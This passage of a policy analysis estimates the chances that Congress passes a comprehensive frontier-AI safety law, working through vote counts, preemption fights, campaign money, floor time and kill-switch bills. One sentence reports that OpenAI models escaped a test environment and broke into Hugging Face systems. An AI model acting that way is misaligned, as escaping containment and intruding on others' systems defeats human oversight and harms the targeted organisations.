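The result is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 43%. The 60% chance that he lets the first kind become law affects this result most, and lowering it to 40% would reduce the total to about 31%. Multiplying the 15% estimate by either total would be a mistake, because that estimate is based on past bills that also needed a President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

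## Test whether the vote would follow party lines

The pivotal votes identified so far depend on assuming that every Democrat wants more AI regulation than every Republican. Supporters would then start with 56 Senate votes and need four more from the Republicans closest to the Democrats. If views on AI don't follow party lines, the missing votes could come from conservatives who rarely join Democrats on taxes or health care, and a bill could pass where left–right scores predict deadlock. Gray and Jenkins found that a wide gridlock interval goes with more non-ideological landmark laws, but this would help an AI bill only in that case.

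A bill with support in both parties can get fewer votes than a party-line bill. If half of each party supported it, it would get 28 Democrats and 22 Republicans, or 50 votes, compared with 56 on a party-line vote. At 60% support in each party, it would get about 34 Democrats and 26 Republicans, just enough to end debate. To reach that threshold, a sponsor has to gain at least four more Republicans than the number of Democrats lost.

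### Where members of each party stand

The table sorts members by the strongest position they have attached their names to. Some of them would settle for less.

| Position | Republicans | Democrats and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit state rules and keep federal ones light | Ted Cruz, Michael Baumgartner | No prominent sponsor |
| One national rule with audits | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin | Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam, and Lori Trahan until November |
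| Federal duties, with states free to go further | Celeste Maloy | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer, and Trahan since November |
| Government testing or approval before release | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal, Adam Schiff |
| A pause or a ban | No prominent sponsor | Bernie Sanders, Elissa Slotkin |

Republicans are far apart on AI legislation. Senator Cruz of Texas has proposed a federal "sandbox" where companies could experiment with AI, and Representative Baumgartner of Washington state has a bill to write preemption into law, according to LegisLetter. Hawley told Raw Story that "there needs to be legislation on this" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). He also called his bill "pretty modest", although its mandatory testing makes it one of the stronger bills.

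Democrats disagree about which harms matter most and how strict to be. LegisLetter describes a group around Yvette Clarke in the House and Ron Wyden in the Senate that wants federal audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring, housing, credit, health care and policing. A member of that group might see a frontier bill as a distraction, or as a bad trade if it cancelled state consumer laws. Sanders and Slotkin want to go much further than Trahan. Slotkin has also proposed a joint House–Senate committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy.

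Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and another Democrat, George Whitesides of California. But joining a caucus doesn't commit anyone to a vote, and small groups of sponsors tend to be bipartisan on any subject. Only five Republicans in this Congress have sponsored any of the seven frontier texts compared earlier, and only one is a senator. The sponsor lists are decent evidence that Republicans can support a safety bill without being moderates, but poor evidence of how many would.

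### What voters want

Polling suggests agreement between the parties. Newsweek reports that a Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Republicans are a little under 30% of the public, so even if everyone who didn't support guardrails were a Republican, about two-thirds of Republicans would still want them.

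The guardrails question is much easier to say yes to than a bill. "Guardrails" could mean a voluntary test or a licence, and someone who distrusts the companies may want action from Congress or the courts, or have no remedy in mind. High public support also doesn't reliably move senators. Roughly nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers in 2013, but the Senate amendment to expand them got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Gun owners who opposed the amendment cared about it more than most of its supporters did.

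The question for AI is therefore how many people would change their vote over it. Sanders says AI became a major campaign issue nationwide in 2026. Smith (2026) says in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue. Both could be right, because the AI dispute that moved voters most was local. Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. People who object to a data centre near their homes may also want safety rules for frontier models, but a member of Congress can meet their objection without voting for such rules.

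### Campaign money and its results

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, worked on opposite sides of the issue. Leading the Future's network, which favours the industry, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and NOTUS (2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its main donors. Public First, partly funded by Anthropic, supports candidates who favour stronger safety rules. By late June 2026 the pro-industry groups had spent $22 million and the pro-safety groups nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026).

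Both networks did well in the primaries. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, one had lost, and two were awaiting their elections. Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races. These records are weak evidence about voters, because each side mostly backed likely winners and the two opposed each other in only one of 35 elections.

The two networks competed in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher in June. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the networks spent $21.3 million on Bores alone, or 42% of their primary spending. Bores had other disadvantages, so the money may not have decided the race. Other legislators will still have noticed that sponsoring a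 safety law can attract spending on this scale.

The general election went badly for the industry's side. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, as did their biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the crypto and AI super PACs together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, after spending $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of that was probably crypto money, since Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had about $34 million.

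Public First overstated the result when it called it "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Republicans lost nine Senate seats in a bad year for the party, and industry-backed candidates would have lost many of these races anyway. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

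The industry is backing candidates from both parties. Leading the Future spent over $1 million to help Democrat Melissa Bean win a House primary in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, according to Fox News. So some of the 56 Democratic senators could be harder to win over than their party suggests. The threat of such spending will also matter more to members in safe seats, who are unlikely to lose in November but can lose a primary.

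### Preemption from the Senate's 99–1 vote to the November bills

Preemption divides both parties more than safety rules do. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the ban, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Under the Senate version, states that enforced their own AI rules would have lost access to a $500 million federal fund.

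Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also objected. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) notes that Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on AI deepfakes and on AI in schools. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exemptions, but the deal collapsed on the final night of voting. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the one vote against.

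The 99-1 margin overstates the Senate's hostility to preemption. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. The ban also included no federal rules to replace the state laws. In a statement printed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Blackburn said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's online safety and privacy, so a bill with real federal duties might have satisfied her.

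The number of Republicans needed to defeat the ban is more informative. Republicans held 53 seats and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote, so they could lose three senators and still keep the ban. When the deal collapsed, its supporters probably expected to lose at least four.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language, this time to attach to the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill in December without that language.

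Trump acted alone while the defence bill was still in the Senate. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that no President or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also asked for a legislative proposal, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026, with preemption among the priorities.

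The June draft of the Great American AI Act was the first bipartisan text to combine federal safety duties with preemption of state laws. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving laws on the use of AI in place. Roll Call reported that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. In practice, federal duties would have replaced those state laws, so a state could have enforced the federal standards but not stricter ones of its own. Some press accounts wrongly concluded that the state laws would survive.

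Objections to the draft came from several directions within days. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption "a generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. Industry groups also had complaints, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

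Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the override in the July FRONTIER Act. It would cover only the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, and would leave states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected in June.

After the election, with Democrats about to control both chambers, the House texts moved further toward leaving room for state rules. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to Jacobs's office, Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, the Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, was also revised that month to set a minimum that states can exceed.

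### The case for one national rule, and the case for state laws

Supporters of one national rule first point to the number of state laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposed. Responding to a frontier AI framework from Cantwell, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must be preemptive to be worth having, because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Other supporters say a patchwork would slow American companies in competing with China. Peters, one of the Democrats behind the July bill, praised uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

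The argument is strongest for rules about how companies train a model. A developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the country. But the argument has so far mattered little in practice for frontier models. New York rewrote its law to follow California's, and most of the 100 laws that supporters count concern deepfakes, hiring or children's use of chatbots, which a frontier statute wouldn't replace. Companies with over $500 million in revenue can also afford to file two similar reports.

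The case for state laws rests on Congress's record. Carson argued that states have been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling is risky when nobody knows which rules will work, because a state can change its law in one session, while Congress took 40 years to fix the 1976 chemicals law.

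Enforcement is another reason. If a federal AI law overrode state laws and a President declined to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law, AI would be less regulated in practice than it is now. Letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law would reduce this risk but not remove it, because they couldn't write the rules, license the verifiers or order a model off the market.

Preemption is valuable in a negotiation because the companies and the President want it and, if EPIC is right, only Congress can provide it. Democrats have little else to offer Republicans who don't much want federal safety duties.

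### How the override changes the vote

The next table shows estimated votes in the new Senate for three versions of a bill, all with the same safety duties. A floor bill lets states set stricter rules. A narrow override, like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, displaces state rules on catastrophic risk. A broad override, like the one in the June draft, displaces all state rules on developing AI models. The group sizes are judgements.

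| Group | Senators | Floor | Narrow override | Broad override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who insist on stronger state laws | 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Democrats who would accept a narrow override | 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Democrats who would accept a broad override | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Democrats opposed to any of the three | 2 | No | No | No |
| Republicans who want states free to go further | 4 | Yes | No | No |
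| Republicans who accept federal duties in exchange for an override | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Republicans opposed to any of the three | 20 | No | No | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **100** | **58** | **62** | **30** |

The floor bill gets 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed to end debate. Adding the narrow override gains 20 Republicans and loses 12 Democrats and four other Republicans, perhaps including Hawley, which brings the total to 62. Widening the override gains nobody in this example and loses 32 more Democrats, which leaves 30 votes. In practice, some Republicans might hold out for the broad version, but the bill would need 30 of them to reach 60.

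The estimate that 20 Republicans would trade duties for an override is the least certain number in the table. The narrow version needs at least 18 of them. In 2025, 18 of the Senate's 47 Democrats, or 38% of the minority party, voted for the GENIUS Act. The same share of 44 Republicans would be 17, one too few. No Republican senator has yet sponsored a bill with this trade, though the three Republicans on the July House bill accepted it.

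The President widens the gap between the two versions. The earlier estimate was a 60% chance that he would sign or acquiesce in a bill with an override, and a 20% chance for a bill with strong federal powers and no override. A floor bill that found its two missing votes would therefore probably meet a veto and need 67 votes, seven more than it had. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues from the veto that the new Congress should settle for light regulation. The vote count supports the milder conclusion that the version most likely to become law probably contains an override that most Democratic sponsors gave up in November.

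The House makes this harder to fix, because Democrats can pass a floor bill there without Republican votes and have little reason to start with a compromise. Jeffries could also pass a narrow override, since he can lose 42 Democrats before he needs Republican votes. More likely, the House produces a floor bill, the Senate produces an override, and the two chambers negotiate late in 2028.

Compromises are possible. The June draft's three-year limit would let Democrats accept an override of state laws that expires under another President. Another model is the 2016 chemicals law, which blocks most state rules on a chemical only after the federal agency has acted on that chemical. A similar AI law would displace state rules on a risk once the federal regulator had set and begun to enforce its own. If the regulator did nothing, the state rules would stand. Companies would dislike the uncertainty,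 but Democrats who distrust this administration would have less reason to vote no. If half of the 12 who insist on state laws accepted it, and none of the 20 Republicans withdrew support, the bill would have 68 votes, one more than the Senate needs to override a veto.

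## Account for committees, leaders and floor time

A bill with 68 supporters in the Senate can still fail if nobody schedules a vote on it. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate with 91 votes in 2024, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote. Committee chairs and party leaders choose which bills move and have time for only a few, so counting supporters alone overstates a bill's odds of passing.

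### Chairs and competing committees

A chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the committee's agenda. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, was reportedly considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July 2026. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he hadn't formally scheduled it and would probably want the administration's approval first. If he waits for that approval, the President will have a say long before Congress sends him a bill.

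A bill can bypass a committee chair. The Senate majority leader can put it directly on the chamber's calendar. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but only after the bill has been in committee for 30 days on which the House met. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it on 23 July, just before the August break, so they could not have used a petition before the election.

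Divided jurisdiction causes a different kind of delay. In its 2024 roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group concluded that AI doesn't fall neatly under any single committee. Sponsors influence where a bill goes by choosing which agency will enforce it. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on the Department of Energy, and a House kill-switch bill on the Department of Homeland Security. Several committee chairs can therefore claim part of the subject, and a combined bill needs most of them to cooperate.

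### What a contested bill costs in days

If opponents in the Senate use all the time the rules allow, supporters usually have to win three votes to end debate: one on taking up the bill, one on the negotiated text that replaces the original, and one on the bill itself. Up to 30 more hours of debate follow each vote. The table assumes the Senate meets Monday to Thursday and lets the 30 hours run overnight.

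| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, week 1 | The leader moves to take up the bill and files a cloture motion |
| Wednesday | 60 senators vote to end debate on taking it up |
| Thursday | The 30 hours end, the Senate takes up the bill, and the leader files cloture on the new text and on the bill |
| Tuesday, week 2 | 60 senators vote to end debate on the new text |
| Wednesday | The Senate adopts the text, and 60 senators vote to end debate on the bill |
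| Thursday | Final vote |

That takes eight session days over two weeks. If the House then changed the bill, a further cloture vote would take most of a third week. The GENIUS Act took longer than the minimum. On 19 May 2025 the Senate voted to end debate on taking up the bill, and it passed the bill about four weeks later, on 17 June, with a recess in between.

The Senate holds votes in roughly 35 weeks a year, so three weeks is about a twelfth of its voting year. Leaders also need that time for nominations, spending bills and the defence bill. The Merkley-Daines proposal to shorten debate after cloture would cut the three 30-hour periods from a total of 90 hours to 36.

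### Why nothing passed in autumn 2026

Pressure for a law was unusually high in September. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic then warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Solender (2026) noted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that large bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises, as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021–22 did.

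The most likely bill was the one Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan reported that it would have combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The negotiators were still debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

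On 11 September, when introduction seemed days away, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a split over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck".

The public explanation is disagreement over how far to go. A one-line item from Newsquawk (2026), a market news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished deal on hold. This evidence is thin because it rests on unnamed sources. The President also gave Republicans little encouragement, writing on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax.

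The main obstacle in the Senate was probably the lack of an agreed text. The two people who could have scheduled a vote, committee chair Cruz and majority leader John Thune, both wanted some kind of bill, and Thune had said he was working on one about AI. Agreement between them might not have been enough. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not involved in negotiating Thune's bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

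Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a finished bill a year earlier. In mid-September they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The bill did not get a vote before the election.

In the House, the leaders were the obstacle. On 16 September seven Democrats and three Republicans, including the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wrote to them demanding urgent action. They pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published part of the letter in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had warned three days earlier against smothering innovation, and he signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess.

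The calendar alone would have made a contested law very difficult to pass by then. If the negotiators had introduced their bill on Thursday 17 September, and Thune had skipped the committee and filed the first cloture motion the next Monday, the Senate's final vote would have come on 1 October, during the House recess. The lame duck is no better, because Congress would struggle to fit a bill that takes two weeks into less than three weeks when it must also pass a funding bill and a defence bill.

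### Who controls the schedule from January

Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. In October she published a six-point framework without legislative text. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would set safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. She has also co-sponsored a more modest bill with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would put CAISI into law and have it write voluntary testing standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill. Splitting it would let the easy parts pass sooner, but Congress could then drop the binding duties.

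Two House committees have a strong claim to the subject. Lori Trahan, who leads the FRONTIER Act, sits on Energy and Commerce, where Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, sits on the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Zoe Lofgren of California wants to chair that committee, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), published the day after the election. Each chair would have some reason to favour the bill written by a member of their own committee. The Speaker can set deadlines for both committees and have the Rules Committee merge their work, so this dispute should delay a bill by months at most if Hakeem Jeffries wants one.

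Senate Democrats argued about AI while choosing their leader. On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he named AI safety as one of three priorities for the new majority. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without people in control.

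Van Hollen replied with a plan to move bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Only 12 senators voted for him over Schumer (Lee 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*), but the vote was about much more than AI.

Schumer has tried to lead on AI before. He convened the working group behind the 2024 roadmap, which was meant to prompt committees to write bills. Axios (2024) reported that the Commerce Committee then had to reschedule a markup several times. Cantwell later told IAPP that the bills that did get through committee "kind of got stuck in the lame duck". This is a poor record, but AI is much more prominent now and some of his own senators are asking for action. The earlier estimate gave a 30% chance that Democratic leaders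 would make a frontier statute a priority. A 40% chance now seems fairer, which would raise the result of that calculation from 9% to about 11%.

### The dispute over a select committee

A select committee is a panel a chamber creates for a particular subject. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both party leaders to create one at the start of the next Congress (Sen. Ruben Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Hickenlooper renewed the idea in a November letter. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately proposed a House select committee to his leaders.

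As of 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest way to set guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Supporters of a select committee can argue that a single panel with expert staff would end the contest between committees. The strongest objection is that the new panel would need members, staff and rules before it could start work, and a Congress lasts only 24 months. Existing chairs would also have to give up some of their power.

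A new AI committee's effect on the odds depends mostly on whether it could send bills to the floor. The atomic energy committee that Slotkin takes as her model had that power. The House select committee on climate change, which a new Democratic majority created in 2007, did not, partly because the chair of Energy and Commerce resisted. Energy and Commerce wrote the climate bill that the House passed two years later. Hickenlooper described a panel that would "complement" the existing committees, which sounds more like the climate committee. Such a panel could inform senators but would probably change the odds of a law very little.

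### Two shortcuts for bills almost nobody opposes

A bill can pass the Senate by unanimous consent in under a minute of floor time if no senator objects. Party leaders' staff ask every senator's office beforehand whether anyone objects, though a senator can also go to the floor and ask for consent directly. Under the House equivalent, suspension of the rules, it takes 146 representatives to defeat a bill if every member votes, compared with one senator under unanimous consent.

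The Take It Down Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House under suspension of the rules. Its sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, the same pair whose talks stalled in 2026. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, but the House didn't act before that Congress ended. The senators reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it again in February, the House passed it in April, and the President signed it in May. It placed a real duty on online platforms, but the first lady campaigned for it and large platforms including Meta supported it.

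John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried the same route for AI safety on 16 September, when he asked for unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The bill would have required companies to have a way to shut down a rogue AI, controlled by the company and not the government. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

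An objection from Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was enough to block passage. He argued the next day that the Senate should first hear from the industry and debate the rules, and that regulating all of it in one day would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told Fox that there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything. If Kennedy was right, other Republicans might have objected if Paul had not.

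The House bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, shares the kill-switch idea but goes much further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a dangerous model. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

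The bill has binding duties, a regulator and penalties, so it would meet the first three conditions of the four-part test. Although its subject is narrow, it would count as a comprehensive statute if passed. Homeland Security's role also makes a change of Senate committee chair important, because a matching bill would probably go to the Homeland Security Committee, which Paul chairs until a Democrat takes over in January.

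### What one objector can do

Paul has often used this power against mandates on business. In 2023 he blocked a bill requiring AM radio in electric vehicles (Keys, *Sen. Rand Paul prevents “unanimous” passage of AM radio bill*, 2023). In September 2025 his demands put a widely supported law on sharing cyber threat information at risk (Axios, *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink*, 2025). The law lapsed on 1 October, and Congress revived it that November in a stopgap funding bill.

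Senators can bargain with an objector. In an April 2026 debate recorded by congress.wiki (2026), one senator said that 99 senators supported the "Spy Fridge" bill and only Senator Paul opposed it. The speaker was blocking Paul's bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, and offered to let it pass if Paul lifted his hold. A majority leader with 60 votes can also overcome an objector, but this can take up to two weeks of Senate floor time, which few narrow bills justify.

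| Bill | Duty on companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Law |
| AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act (2023) | Include AM radio in electric vehicles | One senator blocked it |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | None | Passed committee, then a few senators kept it out of larger bills |
| AI Emergency Button Act (2026) | Have a way to shut down rogue AI | One senator blocked it |

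Even a bill that imposes no duties can fail, as the 2024 AI bill to authorise CAISI's predecessor did. It had broad bipartisan and industry support, but Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. That objection should be weaker now that CAISI has a new name and is part of the Trump administration. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that Cantwell and Young brought the bill back in February.

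One senator's objection is enough to stop a bill from passing by unanimous consent. If each of the 100 senators had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a bill would pass this way only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), or 13% of the time at 2% each. Real objections aren't independent, since they come mostly from a few senators whom sponsors can identify and sometimes satisfy, but a bill that worries even a handful will have difficulty passing this way.

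The next table applies this to two narrow bills passing on their own by 3 January 2029. The percentages are judgements, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Bill | House passes it | No senator objects | President signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in law, with voluntary standards | 70% | 30% | 90% | About 19% |
| Kill switch controlled by the company | 60% | 8% | 60% | About 3% |

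The second bill has much worse odds mainly because Paul has already objected to it and his Senate term runs until January 2029. A version that the largest developers publicly supported would have a better chance, as the Take It Down Act did, though Paul might still object to a mandate that the companies accepted.

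## Combine the evidence into odds for a comprehensive statute

The 19% for a narrow CAISI bill came from multiplying the odds at three steps. The same method works for a comprehensive statute, which must clear more steps, with worse odds at most of them. The result depends heavily on the deadline, because the outgoing Congress has weeks left and the next one has two years.

### Before 3 January 2027

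A comprehensive statute has well under a 1% chance of passing this session. Its most likely source, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar, had stalled by late September without an agreed text. If there is a 5% chance that negotiators settle on a text in December, a 10% chance that leaders then find room for it on the floor or in the defence or funding bill, and a 60% chance that Trump signs it, the overall chance is 0.3%. All three estimates are judgements, and probably generous ones.

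The Senate is still passing other bills. On 19 November it passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would stop prediction markets from offering contracts on war, assassination or a person's death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). But that bill is one short prohibition that few people want to argue against.

The Clarity Act, which would set rules for crypto markets, is a closer comparison. The House passed it in July 2025, but on 10 October traders on the betting exchange Polymarket gave it only a 5% chance of becoming law (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%*, 2026). The Cruz–Klobuchar bill has not been introduced, so its odds should be lower.

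### Five stages in the next Congress

A forecast for a small AI bill shows how quickly the odds fall when a bill must clear several stages. After a committee approved the bill 45 to 0, 535.fyi's *H.R. 7058 — Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act* (2026) gave it a 99% chance of passing the House if it got a vote. But the forecast gave it only a 7% chance of getting that vote, and a 6% chance of then getting through the Senate and the President. Its estimated chance of becoming law was therefore below 1%.

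The next table does the same for a comprehensive statute from January 2027 to January 2029. All fifteen inputs are judgements.

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees in both chambers approve a bill | 35% | 60% | 85% | Democrats will chair every committee, but Schumer's 2024 push for AI bills stalled after repeated delays |
| Leaders give it floor time | 35% | 60% | 80% | A contested bill can take three Senate weeks, and House leaders never scheduled the Kids Online Safety Act |
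| 60 senators vote to end debate | 20% | 40% | 65% | An estimated 58 votes if states can go further, and 62 if the bill narrowly overrides state laws |
| The chambers agree on one text | 45% | 65% | 80% | House sponsors have moved away from the override that the Senate probably needs |
| The President signs, or Congress overrides his veto | 25% | 55% | 75% | An estimated 60% chance that he accepts a bill that overrides state laws, and 20% for one that doesn't |
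| **All five** | **0.3%** | **5%** | **27%** | |

Some evidence supports a higher committee input. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Democrats want to move many bills from January. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reported that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the letter from his office, Sen. Hickenlooper described the time until the presidential election as "a two-year audition" for his party. But a flood of AI bills would compete for the same few weeks of floor time, and some of those voters were thinking about data centres rather than frontier AI safety.

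A 40% chance for the Senate vote seems fair despite the estimate of 62 votes, because a vote count made this far ahead has a wide margin of error and sponsors might insist on the 58-vote version. In June, 535.fyi projected 71 Senate votes for a bill that the House had already passed, and still gave it only a 69% chance of reaching 60.

The 55% for the last stage is higher than the earlier 43%, which was based on the assumption that many bills reaching the President would leave state laws alone. Few such bills would get 60 votes. If 85% of the bills that reach him override some state laws, the result is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 54%, and a small chance of a successful veto override adds about a point.

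The product of the high estimates is nearly a hundred times the product of the low ones, because modest differences compound over five stages. Both extremes are unlikely, since each would require all five judgements to be wrong in the same direction.

### Why plain multiplication gives too low a number

Multiplying the numbers is exact only if each is the chance that a bill clears a stage after clearing the earlier ones. The central column's numbers are instead averages over every way the next Congress could go, including ones where leaders have no interest in the subject. A bill that reaches a Senate vote is probably one that leaders wanted and have already bargained over, so its odds there are better than average.

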